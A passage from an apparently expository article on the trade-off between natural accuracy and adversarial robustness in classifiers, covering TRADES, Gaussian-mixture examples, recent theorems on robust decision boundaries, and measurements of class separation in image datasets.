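The first term is the cross-entropy on the unperturbed image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over labels of p_i(X) log( p_i(X)/p_i(X′) ), which is zero when the two lists match and positive otherwise. The stability weight β equals 1/λ, and it now multiplies the whole penalty rather than rescaling the scores inside it. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) instead uses λ for the multiplier itself, so a larger λ there means more emphasis on robustness.

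The KL penalty is not an upper bound on the boundary error. Suppose there are two labels and a perturbation lowers the probability of the predicted label from 0.9 to 0.6. The prediction stays the same, but the penalty is 0.226. Another perturbation that lowers the probability from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the prediction, but the penalty is only 0.0008. The penalty is more than 280 times as large for the harmless change as for the harmful one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) likewise concludes that TRADES loses calibration when it approximates the divergence term.

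The inner maximum also needs an approximation. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues took ten PGD steps of 0.007 each within a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. They started the search from the image plus a little random noise, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the original image. They then adjusted the weights to lower the whole objective at the perturbed image the search found. *SORA* (2026) still describes this procedure as the standard one and uses it with β = 6.

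PGD may miss the worst perturbation, which makes the penalty too small. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that some training runs produced gradient masking, in which the gradients no longer point towards nearby errors, so PGD missed them and seriously overestimated the network's robustness. The paper compares this to the problem with logit pairing, an earlier method that also penalised differences between the outputs for original and perturbed images. Researchers abandoned logit pairing because its robustness was unreliable.

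The theorem thus motivates TRADES but guarantees nothing about the networks TRADES produces, so evidence that the method works has to come from attacking those networks.

### How it differs from plain adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues' form of adversarial training minimises the average of max φ( f(X′)Y ), the worst loss against the true label. If the loss is at least 1 on every error, this average is an upper bound on adversarial risk. The objective has no separate term for the unperturbed image and no weight to adjust. In the alternating example with hinge loss and scores of ±1, its value is 2 for the Bayes classifier and 1 for the constant one, so it always favours the constant classifier, whereas TRADES can favour either.

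Zhang and colleagues argue that the plain objective may be a loose bound in complex problems and may fail to capture the trade-off. They are right about the trade-off, since the plain objective gives no way to put more weight on natural accuracy. Their argument about looseness is weaker, because their own bound can also be loose and the KL penalty is not a bound.

Frank studies what the plain objective guarantees, comparing a classifier's adversarial risk with the lowest achievable adversarial risk instead of the lowest natural risk. If some classifier has zero adversarial risk, the adversarial risk of f is at most its worst-case loss divided by φ(0), where φ(0) = 1 for the hinge loss. Otherwise the guarantee can fail, and no convex loss works for every distribution.

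In a known counterexample, training can bring the worst-case hinge loss as close to its minimum as one likes and still produce twice the lowest possible adversarial risk. Inputs are uniform on the interval from −ε to ε, with both labels equally likely everywhere. A constant classifier has an adversarial risk of 1/2, the lowest possible. Now let f be 1/n everywhere except at 0, where it is −1/n. The attacker can reach both predicted labels from every input, so the adversarial risk is 1. Yet the worst-case hinge loss is 1 + 1/n, which approaches its minimum of 1 as n grows. Frank calls such a distribution atypical. When the data have a continuous density, the problem disappears if the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk is essentially unique.

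The two objectives also treat mistakes differently. If the network mislabels an image, plain adversarial training pulls the prediction at X′ towards the true label. The TRADES penalty only pulls it towards the prediction at X, so it also discourages changes in the prediction that would correct the mistake. But the penalty needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists several later variants, including MART, which puts extra emphasis on examples that the network gets wrong.

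*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* reports that TRADES and plain adversarial training behave similarly in practice when the training labels are correct. When the labels are completely random, TRADES can still fit the training set, while plain adversarial training suffers from unstable gradients. This suggests that some differences between their results come from how easily each objective can be optimised, which the bound does not describe.

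### The original CIFAR-10 results

In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 comparison, TRADES achieved a better combination of accuracy and robustness than the other methods. An entry based on TRADES had already placed first among about 2,000 submissions in a competition at the 2018 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The average ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool that entry was 11.41% larger than for the runner-up.

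The table splits their CIFAR-10 results, in percentages, according to the identity. The attack was PGD with 20 steps, so the boundary error and adversarial risk are lower bounds. Stability training is an earlier method that penalises changes in the output under random noise instead of under the worst perturbation.

| Training | Natural risk | Boundary error | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability training | 5.36 | 94.49 | 99.85 |
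| Plain adversarial training | 12.70 | 40.26 | 52.96 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 11.36 | 39.50 | 50.86 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 15.08 | 28.31 | 43.39 |

Stability training left almost every correctly labelled image open to attack. A penalty on changes in the output helps little unless the search finds the harmful directions. TRADES at β = 6 had 2.4 points more natural risk than plain adversarial training but 12 points less boundary error. At β = 1 it had less of both, so plain adversarial training had not reached the best trade-off possible on these data. The objective may not account for all of the advantage, since details such as when training stops and how strongly it penalises large weights also affect such results.

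The choice of attack could even reverse the ranking. Under the L-BFGS attack, the network with β = 1 had a robust accuracy of 84.41% and the one with β = 6 only 81.58%. Under PGD, the network with β = 6 led by more than seven percentage points. L-BFGS caused so few errors that its figures mostly reflected natural accuracy.

Later attacks lowered robust accuracy only moderately. On their code page, Zhang and colleagues invited others to attack the network trained with β = 6. Its robust accuracy fell from 56.61% to 53.08% under AutoAttack and to 52.92% under the strongest attack submitted. The 52.92% result raises the boundary error from 28.3% to 32.0%.

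### What happens as the stability weight grows

Zhang and colleagues also trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, with values of β from 0.1 to 5. Again, all figures except β are percentages, measured with 20 steps of PGD.

| β | Natural risk | Boundary error | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.69 | 64.78 | 73.47 |
| 0.4 | 12.09 | 46.41 | 58.50 |
| 1 | 12.99 | 42.33 | 55.32 |
| 2 | 14.78 | 37.00 | 51.78 |
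| 3 | 16.18 | 34.15 | 50.33 |
| 4 | 17.10 | 32.65 | 49.75 |
| 5 | 18.28 | 31.08 | 49.36 |

Each point of robustness gained comes with a larger loss of natural accuracy as β grows. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 4.3 points of natural risk and removes 18.2 points of adversarial risk. Raising it from 4 to 5 adds 1.2 points and removes only 0.4, so the network makes about three more errors on unchanged images for each error it avoids under attack.

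The best value of the stability weight β has to be found empirically. Natural risk and boundary error count equally in the identity, but β = 1 need not give the lowest adversarial risk, because the KL penalty can be tiny when a label flips and large when it does not. In the experiment, adversarial risk was still falling at β = 5. The paper's code page recommends trying values between 1 and 10.

On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, the same sweep lowered natural accuracy far less, from 99.41% to 99.16%, while robust accuracy rose from 91.09% to 95.65%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the task is easier.

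They take the sweep as confirmation of their theory of the trade-off. It shows that one network, trained in one way on one dataset, loses natural accuracy as the penalty grows. But at β = 1, the larger network in the earlier table had both a lower natural risk than ResNet-18 (11.36% against 12.99%) and a lower adversarial risk (50.86% against 55.32%). The sweep's curve therefore depends on the network, and it does not show how close any classifier could come to having both risks at zero.

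## Two overlapping bell curves and how far the robust boundary moves

The sweep over β shows the trade-off for one network. Finding the best trade-off any classifier could achieve requires data with a known distribution, and two bell curves on a line are enough. With these curves, accuracy and robustness conflict much less than they do with the alternating labels.

Suppose 80% of inputs have the label −1 and follow a normal distribution with mean −1, while the other 20% have the label +1 and mean +1. Both distributions have variance 1, and the attacker can move an input by up to ε = 0.5. A classifier that returns +1 above a threshold t has

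natural risk = 0.2·Φ(t − 1) + 0.8·Φ(−t − 1),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z.

The Bayes threshold is where the two curves cross after each is multiplied by its class's share. At x, the weighted −1 curve is 4e^(−2x) times as high as the weighted +1 curve, so they cross at x = ln(4)/2 ≈ 0.693.

Under attack, an input with label +1 produces an error if it lies below t + 0.5, and one with label −1 if it lies above t − 0.5. The adversarial risk is therefore what the natural risk would be if the means were only −0.5 and +0.5. With those means the ratio of the curves is 4e^(−x), and the crossing moves to ln 4 = 1.386. For means of −μ and +μ, shares π₀ and π₁ for the labels −1 and +1, and any ε below μ, the robust threshold is

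t = ln(π₀/π₁) / (2(μ − ε)).

| Classifier | Natural risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes, threshold 0.693 | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| Robust, threshold 1.386 | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Always −1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Under attack, the Bayes classifier does worse than one that ignores its input. The robust classifier does better, but only by 1.4 percentage points.

At the Bayes threshold, the attacker can push common-class inputs across from as low as 0.193 and rare-class inputs from as high as 1.193. The common class's weighted curve is twice as high at 0.193 as the rare class's is at 1.193, so moving the threshold slightly to the right prevents two errors under attack for each one it adds. Moving it all the way to the robust threshold raises the rare class's error rate on unperturbed inputs from 38% to 65% and lowers the common class's from 4.5% to 0.9%. The robust threshold equals the Bayes threshold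 for a common class sixteen times as frequent as the rare one, instead of four times.

A more complex classifier would not help. Whatever the classifier, the attacker can move every +1 input left by 0.5 and every −1 input right by 0.5. A classifier's adversarial risk is at least its natural risk on these shifted data, which no classifier can get below 18.6%. Dobriban and colleagues, who plot the two risks for these same values, proved the stronger result that for every classifier, some single threshold does at least as well on both risks. The thresholds between 0.693 and 1.386 therefore give all the best combinations, and within that range lowering one risk always raises the other.

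### Equal shares and a third class

If the classes are equally common, ln(π₀/π₁) is zero and the threshold stays at 0 for every budget below 1. The natural risk is then 15.9%, and the adversarial risk at ε = 0.5 is 30.9%. The attacker nearly doubles the error rate, but the same classifier minimizes both risks, so there is no trade-off between them.

Dobriban and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to show a trade-off caused by class imbalance, which they note is common in real datasets. Their theorem covers inputs of any dimension when the attacker has an ℓ2 budget and both classes spread equally in all directions. Only the position along the line through the two means then matters, so the problem reduces to one dimension. The trade-off worsens as the budget grows. With class shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the robust threshold at ε = 0.75 is 2.77, and its natural risk is 19.2%, barely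 below the 20% from always returning −1.

With three classes, the robust boundary can move even when the classes are equally common. If their means are −1, 0 and +1 and each has variance 1, the Bayes classifier returns the middle label between −0.5 and 0.5. Among classifiers that give the middle class a single interval (possibly empty), the one with the lowest adversarial risk keeps these thresholds until ε reaches about 0.09. Then both thresholds jump to 0, so the classifier never returns the middle label, and the natural risk rises from 41.1% to 43.9%. Removing the middle interval lowers the number of boundaries where an attacker can cause errors from two to one. Dobriban and colleagues derived the general condition for this jump. They conjecture that no other kind of classifier does better, but they could prove it only for some class shares and some families of classifier.

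### When the boundary turns

In several dimensions, a robust boundary can also change direction, so accuracy and robustness can conflict even when the two classes are equally common. Suppose the class means are (1, 0.4) and (−1, −0.4), both features have variance 1, and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.3. The Bayes classifier weights the features by their means, 1 and 0.4. Dobriban and colleagues showed that the best linear classifier against this attacker first moves each feature's mean toward zero by ε, or sets it to zero if it is smaller than ε. This gives weights of 0.7 and 0.1, so the second feature's weight drops from two fifths of the first's to one seventh. Natural risk rises from 14.1% to 14.8%, and adversarial risk falls from 24.6% to 24.0%.

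Nonlinear classifiers cannot improve on this adversarial risk either. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) proves this for ℓ∞ attackers, even with unequal class shares and correlated features. In the example, the attacker can move the two means to (0.7, 0.1) and (−0.7, −0.1), and even the Bayes classifier for the shifted classes errs 24.0% of the time.

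An ℓ2 attacker turns the boundary too if some features are noisier than others. Take two equally common classes with means (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), and let the first feature have variance 1 and the second only 0.25. The Bayes classifier divides each mean by its variance, so the weights are 1 and 2, and the quieter feature counts for more. But the attacker can shift the quiet feature as far as the noisy one. The best robust weights are

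mean / (variance + τ),

where τ starts at zero and grows with the budget. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.64, τ is 1 and the weights are 0.5 and 0.4, so the order of importance has reversed. Natural risk goes from 7.9% to 9.7%, and adversarial risk from 34.4% to 29.5%.

This formula underlies an October 2026 theorem about transformers, the network design used in large language models. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied a simplified transformer with linear attention. The network receives labelled examples together with the input to be classified, and it adapts to the examples without changing its weights. Every task has two equally common bell-shaped classes, and the tasks differ by a random rotation of the space. The labelled examples are clean, and the attacker perturbs only the new input, within an ℓ2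 budget smaller than the length of the mean.

Kumano compared the natural risk of the adversarially trained network with that of the Bayes classifier, given infinitely many training tasks and infinitely many examples per task. A gap remains exactly when ε > 0 and r ≥ 2, where r is the number of different variances among the directions in which the class means differ. Formally, r counts the distinct eigenvalues of the covariance matrix for which the mean has a nonzero component in the eigenspace. In the last example, r is 2. If both features had the same variance, r would be 1, adding τ would shrink both weights by the same factor, and the boundary would not turn.

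The theorem assumes at least r layers and training that finds the true minimum of a suitable smooth loss, such as the logistic loss. Under these assumptions, the network reaches the lowest adversarial risk possible for any classifier on each task, so the lost accuracy is not due to a flaw in the network or its training. Under the same condition, with ε > 0 and r ≥ 2, an ordinarily trained network never reaches the lowest adversarial risk, however much data it is trained on.

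Kumano also trained six-layer transformers on two-class problems made from image collections, using the usual softmax attention, which the theorem does not cover. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered natural accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, it raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4%, while natural accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a drop no larger than the standard deviation across five runs. These changes are in the direction the theorem predicts, but the experiments don't test the condition on r, because nobody knows the covariance of such images well enough to determine r.

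### A limit on how far the boundary can move

These examples all have bell-shaped classes. In October 2026, Morris and colleagues proved limits on how far the robust boundary can lie from the Bayes boundary for two classes of much more general shape, when the classifier may be any division of the space into two regions. The distance is at most a constant times √ε, and at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. In the one-dimensional example, the threshold moves by 0.693·ε/(1 − ε), which is roughly proportional to ε when ε is small.

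The distance is the Hausdorff distance between the two regions labelled +1. To find it, take the point of either region that lies farthest from the other region, and measure how far away it is. The theorem measures this only inside a fixed bounded part of the space, and it needs several assumptions:

- The two classes have continuous densities, and everywhere at least one of them is positive.
- Near the Bayes boundary the densities change at a limited rate.
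- Their difference, with each density weighted by its class's share, grows at least in proportion to the distance from that boundary. The Bayes classifier is then the only one with the lowest natural risk.
- The Bayes boundary may have corners but no infinitely sharp cusps. The stronger bound also requires a boundary that suits the attacker's norm: for ℓ2, one whose direction changes at a limited rate, while for ℓ∞ certain shapes with flat sides also qualify.

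A corner shows where the square root comes from. When ε is small, the attacker can cause errors in a thin strip along the boundary, so the damage is roughly proportional to ε times the boundary's length. Suppose the region labelled +1 is a wedge, and the classifier rounds off its tip over a distance r. This shortens the boundary in proportion to r, which reduces the damage in proportion to εr. The rounding also mislabels an area proportional to r², in which the two densities differ by at most about r, so natural risk increases in proportion to r³. The net benefit is largest when r is proportional to √ε. A smooth boundary has no tip to round off. If the region is a disc, for example, shrinking it shortens the boundary, and the best reduction in radius is proportional to ε. Morris and colleagues use these two cases to argue that their rates cannot be improved, though they call the corner calculation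 heuristic.

An earlier bound by two of the same researchers had the rate ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 dimensions and a perturbation budget of ε = 8/255, this is 0.999, so reducing the budget would hardly have tightened the bound. The new rates do not depend on the dimension, but the constants in front of them do. In the smooth case, for otherwise comparable densities, the constant grows in proportion to d. At the CIFAR-10 values above, the new bound may well be larger than the whole range of pixel values. It is most informative about what happens as ε shrinks for fixed data.

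A second theorem covers classifiers fitted to finitely many samples, on a bounded domain where both densities stay above a positive level. The same rates hold with high probability, but the number of samples must grow roughly like ε^(−3d/2) for the √ε bound and slightly faster than ε^(−2d) for the bound of order ε. Morris and colleagues summarise the requirement as at most about 1/ε^(3d). Their most optimistic estimate is still about 1/ε^d, because samples must land near every part of a boundary whose position is unknown. For CIFAR-10-sized images and ε = 8/255, the weakest proven requirement, ε^(−3d/2), has more than 6,900 digits. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the finite-sample theorem cannot explain how networks trained on it behave.

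### From distance to risk

Morris and colleagues call what they bound geometric accuracy, and it is not the same as natural accuracy. The alternating labels show how far apart the two can be. A classifier that always returns +1 labels the whole line +1, and every point of the line is within ε of an interval whose true label is +1. The distance between its +1 region and that of the Bayes classifier is therefore at most ε, yet it is wrong on half of all inputs. (The theorem does not apply there, because the densities jump at every change of label.)

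With bell curves, a small shift in the threshold does cause only a small loss of natural accuracy. Moving the threshold a distance s from 0.693 changes the predicted labels only of inputs between the old and new thresholds. At each point in that interval, the extra natural risk is the difference between the two weighted curves. This difference is zero at 0.693, where the curves cross, and at first grows by 0.152 per unit of distance. For small s, the total extra risk is therefore about the area of a triangle with base s and height 0.152s, which is 0.076s². Since s is about 0.693ε for a small budget ε, the loss of natural accuracy is about 0.037ε².

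Using the robust threshold lowers natural accuracy by 0.010 percentage points at ε = 0.05 and by 0.044 points at ε = 0.1. (At ε = 0.5 the shift is too large for the triangle approximation to be accurate, and the true loss is 2.5 points.) The benefit is just as small. At ε = 0.1 the attacker adds 1.6 points to the Bayes classifier's error rate, and moving the threshold removes only about 0.04 points of that increase. The rest comes from inputs that lie close to any sensible threshold. For small ε, then, this example has a large gap between natural and adversarial risk but almost no trade-off.

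The triangle argument also applies in the setting of Morris and colleagues, because their assumptions limit how fast the densities can separate near the boundary. If the boundary has finite area within the bounded region, a shift of order ε adds natural risk of order ε², and a shift of order √ε adds at most order ε.

### When no accurate predictor is smooth

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, approached the question from the other side and proved when a cost is unavoidable. The intuition is that if every nearly optimal predictor changes sharply over short distances, robustness must come at the expense of accuracy. For classification, the basic inequality is

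R_nat(f) + R_adv(f) ≥ Pr[ some perturbation within ε changes f's label for X ].

To see why, take an input whose predicted label the attacker can change. If f labels it correctly, the change produces an adversarial error. If f labels it wrongly, it already counts as both a natural and an adversarial error. Either way, it adds at least one error to the left side. The remaining inputs lie in what Bahmani calls the ε-core of a decision region, the part that the attacker cannot push an input out of.

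The inequality implies a trade-off if all classifiers with nearly the lowest natural risk have small cores. These classifiers must then have high adversarial risk, and only a less accurate classifier can have a low one. The Bayes classifier for the alternating labels has no cores, so the right side of the inequality is 1.

For the constant classifier the right side is 0, but the two risks add up to 1. Bahmani's more general lemma closes this gap by comparing two different inputs, X and X′, whose labels may depend on each other. If X′ is always the partner of X in the neighbouring interval, the lemma reproduces the pairing argument and its bound for every classifier.

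The same approach works for regression, where the predictor returns a number and the loss is the squared error. Suppose the true value is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of standard deviation σ, and the features are uncorrelated with variance 1. An accurate linear predictor must have weights close to the true ones, so an ℓ2 attacker can shift its output by about ε times the length of the true weight vector. Bahmani shows that once this shift is much larger than σ, no linear predictor can keep its adversarial risk close to the lowest natural risk, unless the noise is already much larger than the signal. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, the largest tolerable ε shrinks like 1/√d as the number of features d grows at a fixed signal-to-noise ratio.

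A further theorem turns this into a necessary condition on the data for accuracy and robustness both to be close to ideal. An accurate predictor has to vary about as much as the labels do, so the permitted class must contain a function that varies that much across the data but changes little within distance ε of typical inputs.

This result establishes a trade-off, and Morris and colleagues prove a limit on how far robust training moves the boundary. The two results are compatible because they hold under different conditions. Morris and colleagues fix the data and let the perturbation budget ε shrink. Under their assumptions, the share of inputs within ε of a smooth Bayes boundary shrinks in proportion to ε, and so does Bahmani's lower bound for the Bayes classifier. In the one-dimensional example at ε = 0.1, about 3% of inputs lie that close to the threshold, so the bound only requires the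 two risks to add up to at least about 3%, and the natural risk alone is 11.2%.

When the budget is large compared with the distance over which accurate predictions have to change, Bahmani's bound matters and the theorem of Morris and colleagues guarantees little. The theorem's assumptions can hold if the labels alternate smoothly instead of abruptly, but its constant depends on the densities and must grow as the intervals narrow. Restricting the classifier can produce the same conflict, because some model classes contain no predictor that is both smooth and accurate, even if one exists outside them. Bahmani also warns against generalising from the models that theorists usually analyse, because most of them have a simple, nearly linear predictor that is close to optimal. The bell curves are such a model. Whether images resemble them more than the alternating labels depends on how many images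 lie within the budget of a change in the true label.

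## Whether classes in image datasets lie far enough apart

Zhang and colleagues, like most other researchers, define adversarial risk on the assumption that the true label stays the same within the perturbation budget. In the example with alternating labels, the true label always changes within the budget, so every accurate classifier has a high adversarial risk. For photographs, the questions are whether such cases should count as errors and how often they occur.

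### Excusing perturbations that change the true label

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, objected to counting them. If a perturbation turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, "dog" is the right answer, and a classifier should not be penalised for giving it. Their corrected definition uses a reference classifier g, such as a person, to settle the true label of every possible input. A perturbation δ within the budget is adversarial for f at x only if

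f(x) = g(x), g(x + δ) = g(x) and f(x + δ) ≠ g(x).

The corrected adversarial risk is the share of inputs that have such a perturbation. It leaves out errors on unperturbed inputs, so it corresponds to the boundary error.

Suggala and colleagues then considered training that minimises the natural risk plus β times the corrected risk. They proved that if g is a Bayes classifier, every minimiser is also a Bayes classifier, whatever the value of β. In that case, g itself has the lowest possible natural risk, and its corrected risk is zero because that risk counts only perturbations that leave g's label unchanged. It therefore minimises both terms at once, and any classifier with a higher natural risk has a higher sum.

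With the alternating labels, the Bayes classifier has an adversarial risk of 1 but a corrected risk of 0. Inputs are just as easy to push across a boundary, but crossing it no longer counts as an error.

The theorem depends heavily on the reference g being a Bayes classifier. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, suppose that a person looks only at the strong feature and is right 95% of the time. Shifting the weak features does not change this person's answer but usually changes the Bayes classifier's, so the shift counts as an attack and the conflict between accuracy and robustness returns. Suggala and colleagues acknowledge that when g is not a Bayes classifier, raising β pulls the solution away from the Bayes classifier and towards g. This could well be true of images, since people score below the best networks on some benchmarks.

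They also found that the usual definition causes no conflict if some Bayes classifier has a margin, meaning that inputs fall within ε of its decision boundary with probability zero. If no Bayes classifier has a margin, minimising the sum lowers natural accuracy once β is large enough.

Their illustration uses inputs spread evenly over two squares of side 2, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The label is +1 with probability 0.7 in the right square and 0.3 in the left. The gap between the squares is 2 wide, so an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of up to 1 cannot push an input across the midline. Linear classifiers trained on 100,000 samples had the lowest possible natural risk, 0.3, for budgets up to 1, but some had a higher natural risk at larger budgets. At a budget of 1.6, the attacker can push 30% of inputs across the midline. A classifier that splits the squares there has an adversarial risk of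 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, slightly more than the 0.5 of a constant classifier.

Noisy labels therefore create a trade-off only if the more probable label changes within the budget. Noise still limits robust accuracy, which cannot exceed 70% in this example. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) makes the related point that uncertain labels make it harder to be correct throughout a neighbourhood.

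### Matching the label probabilities of the perturbed image

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, put the blame on the training loss. Suppose that 90% of people would call a picture a cat, and 70% would say the same of a slightly perturbed copy. "Cat" is the best label for both, but adversarial training pushes the network towards 90% for both. Write p(x) for the true label probabilities at x and q(x) for the network's. Pang and colleagues describe adversarial training as minimising the average of

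max over x′ within ε of x of KL( p(x) ‖ q(x′) ),

and they propose replacing p(x) with p(x′). They call the new objective SCORE, for self-consistent robust error. It is lowest when the network gives the true probabilities everywhere, whereas the usual objective generally favours a network that is too smooth.

Minimising SCORE directly would require knowing how the true probabilities change around each training image. Pang and colleagues get around this by replacing KL with a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Let U be the usual objective with this distance, and let C be the average, over inputs, of the largest distance between p(x) and p(x′) within the budget. Then

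|U − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ U + C.

Lowering U at first lowers the upper limit on SCORE. Once U falls below C, lowering it further raises the lower limit, because the network is becoming smoother than the true function. In a one-dimensional simulation where C was about 0.12, SCORE began to rise when U fell to about that value.

In practice they replaced KL with the squared error and capped the loss. For a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, natural accuracy rose from 81.47% to 83.75% and robust accuracy from 49.14% to 49.57%. With plain adversarial training, natural accuracy rose by 0.3 points and robust accuracy by 1.2 points.

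These gains support the explanation only modestly. The bounds above hold for true distances, but those worked poorly. Euclidean distance gave a natural accuracy of at most 78.5%, compared with 83.2% for KL, and no better robustness. The squared error also has a bound, but it may have helped simply because it is easier to optimise.

Pang and colleagues keep the usual count of errors for testing because they assume that the most probable label stays the same within the perturbation budget. Their argument that accuracy and robustness are compatible therefore also depends on the classes being far enough apart. They expect some trade-off to remain in practice when training data are limited.

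### The smallest distance between classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* measured how far apart classes lie in four image datasets, including SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class version of ImageNet. For every training and test image, an exact search found the closest training image with a different label, using the ℓ∞ distance. If two images are more than 2ε apart, an attacker limited to changes of size ε cannot turn both into the same image.

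| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances exceed 2ε. In the training sets, they do so by a factor of 1.5 for SVHN and 18 for Restricted ImageNet. These figures exclude a few faulty images. SVHN contains one picture twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and another image that is clearly mislabelled. Restricted ImageNet contains three pictures labelled both as a cat and as a dog, plus two very noisy images. Including the duplicates would make the smallest distance zero, but so few images hardly affect accuracy.

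The paper then proves that separated classes allow a perfect classifier. Let A be the set of all inputs with the label +1 and B the set of all inputs with the label −1, and suppose that the two sets are at least 2r apart. Define

f(x) = ( dist(x, B) − dist(x, A) ) / 2r,

and let the sign of f be the label. For an input in A, the distance to A is zero and the distance to B is at least 2r, so f(x) is at least 1. Moving the input by less than r changes each distance by less than r. This changes f by less than 1, so f stays positive. The same argument works for B, so natural and adversarial risk are both zero for any budget below r.

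With more than two classes, the classifier returns the label of the closest class. If each CIFAR-10 class consisted only of its training images, one of these images perturbed by 0.031 would be at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from every other class.

### From a sample to the whole distribution

The sets A and B must contain every image that each class could produce, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. The paper acknowledges this gap but argues that any closer pairs are too rare to appear in the test sets. It concludes that the trade-off for images is not intrinsic.

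That inference fails for the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from it, each with 10,000 weak features of variance 1, any two inputs would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, over 30 times the 2ε of 0.12. The sample would easily pass the separation test, because random points in thousands of dimensions tend to lie far apart whatever their labels. A classifier based on distances to these inputs would label all 50,000 correctly under attack. Yet on the full distribution, no classifier with 99% natural accuracy can have more than 19% robust accuracy.

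A control experiment in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* supports the same conclusion. When the CIFAR-10 images received random labels, the smallest distance was still 0.125 between training images and 0.098 between test and training images, both above 0.062. Nobody can predict random labels for new images, so separation in a sample does not show that an accurate classifier exists.

The average distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one with a different label was 0.479 with the real labels and 0.476 with random ones. With random labels, about nine in ten of the other images have a different label, so 0.476 is roughly the average distance to the nearest image of any class. A typical image is therefore hardly closer to its own class than to the others, and a classifier that used only distances to the training images would have little information about the class of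 a new one.

The paper also reports results for standard networks trained on data that included the test images. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, these networks had a natural accuracy of at least 99.99% and a robust accuracy of at least 99.9%. Ordinary network designs can therefore fit these images accurately and robustly. But because the training data included the test images, the scores do not show that a network can do the same on new images.

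### Pairing images that an attacker can merge

The smallest distance between classes doesn't show how many images lie too close together. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, showed how to use the number of close pairs to calculate the lowest adversarial risk any classifier can have. If two images from different classes are within 2ε of each other, an attacker can move both to the same point between them, where a classifier can label at most one correctly. Each such pair therefore causes at least one error, as long as no image is counted in two pairs. The best bound comes from a maximum matching, the largest set of close pairs that share no image.

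Suppose that cats lie at 0, 1 and 4 on a line, dogs lie at 0.6, 4.7 and 7, and ε is 0.5. The pairs within a distance of 1 are 0 and 0.6, 1 and 0.6, and 4 and 4.7. The first two pairs share the dog at 0.6, so the largest matching has two pairs, and any classifier gets at least two of the six inputs wrong under attack. A classifier that returns "cat" below 4.6 and "dog" above it gets only the dogs at 0.6 and 4.7 wrong under attack, so it reaches this minimum error of 1/3. König's theorem, a result from graph theory, guarantees that some classifier always reaches the bound.

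This small example also contains a trade-off. Without an attack, this classifier gets the dog at 0.6 wrong, so its natural risk is 1/6. Under attack, a classifier with no natural errors misclassifies both the cat at 1 and the dog at 0.6, because the attacker can move each onto the other. It also misclassifies one of the pair at 4 and 4.7, so its adversarial risk is at least 1/2.

For continuous distributions, optimal transport replaces matching. It moves one class's probability onto the other's so that as little of it as possible travels farther than 2ε. If the classes are equally common and C is the smallest fraction that must travel farther than 2ε, the lowest possible adversarial risk is (1 − C)/2. In the example, one cat in three has no partner, so C is 1/3 and the formula again gives a risk of 1/3.

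Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. For ℓ∞ attackers the bound was almost always zero, which means that some classifier makes no errors on the sample even under attack. This agrees with the distance measurements. The bound jumped to 1/2 at a budget of 0.5, where the attacker can make any two images identical by moving each pair of corresponding pixel values to their midpoint.

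For ℓ2 attackers, the bound rose above zero at large budgets, but adversarially trained networks did worse than the bound, and the gap grew with the budget. Adversarial training stopped working altogether beyond budgets of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The gap was largest on CIFAR-10, even though the bound for CIFAR-10 reached 1/2 at a much larger budget than the bounds for the other two datasets. Something other than the distance between the sampled images must therefore limit these networks.

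The bound for a sample can be far below the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can achieve on the full distribution. For the 50,000 inputs from the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the bound would be zero, although every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 5% on that distribution.

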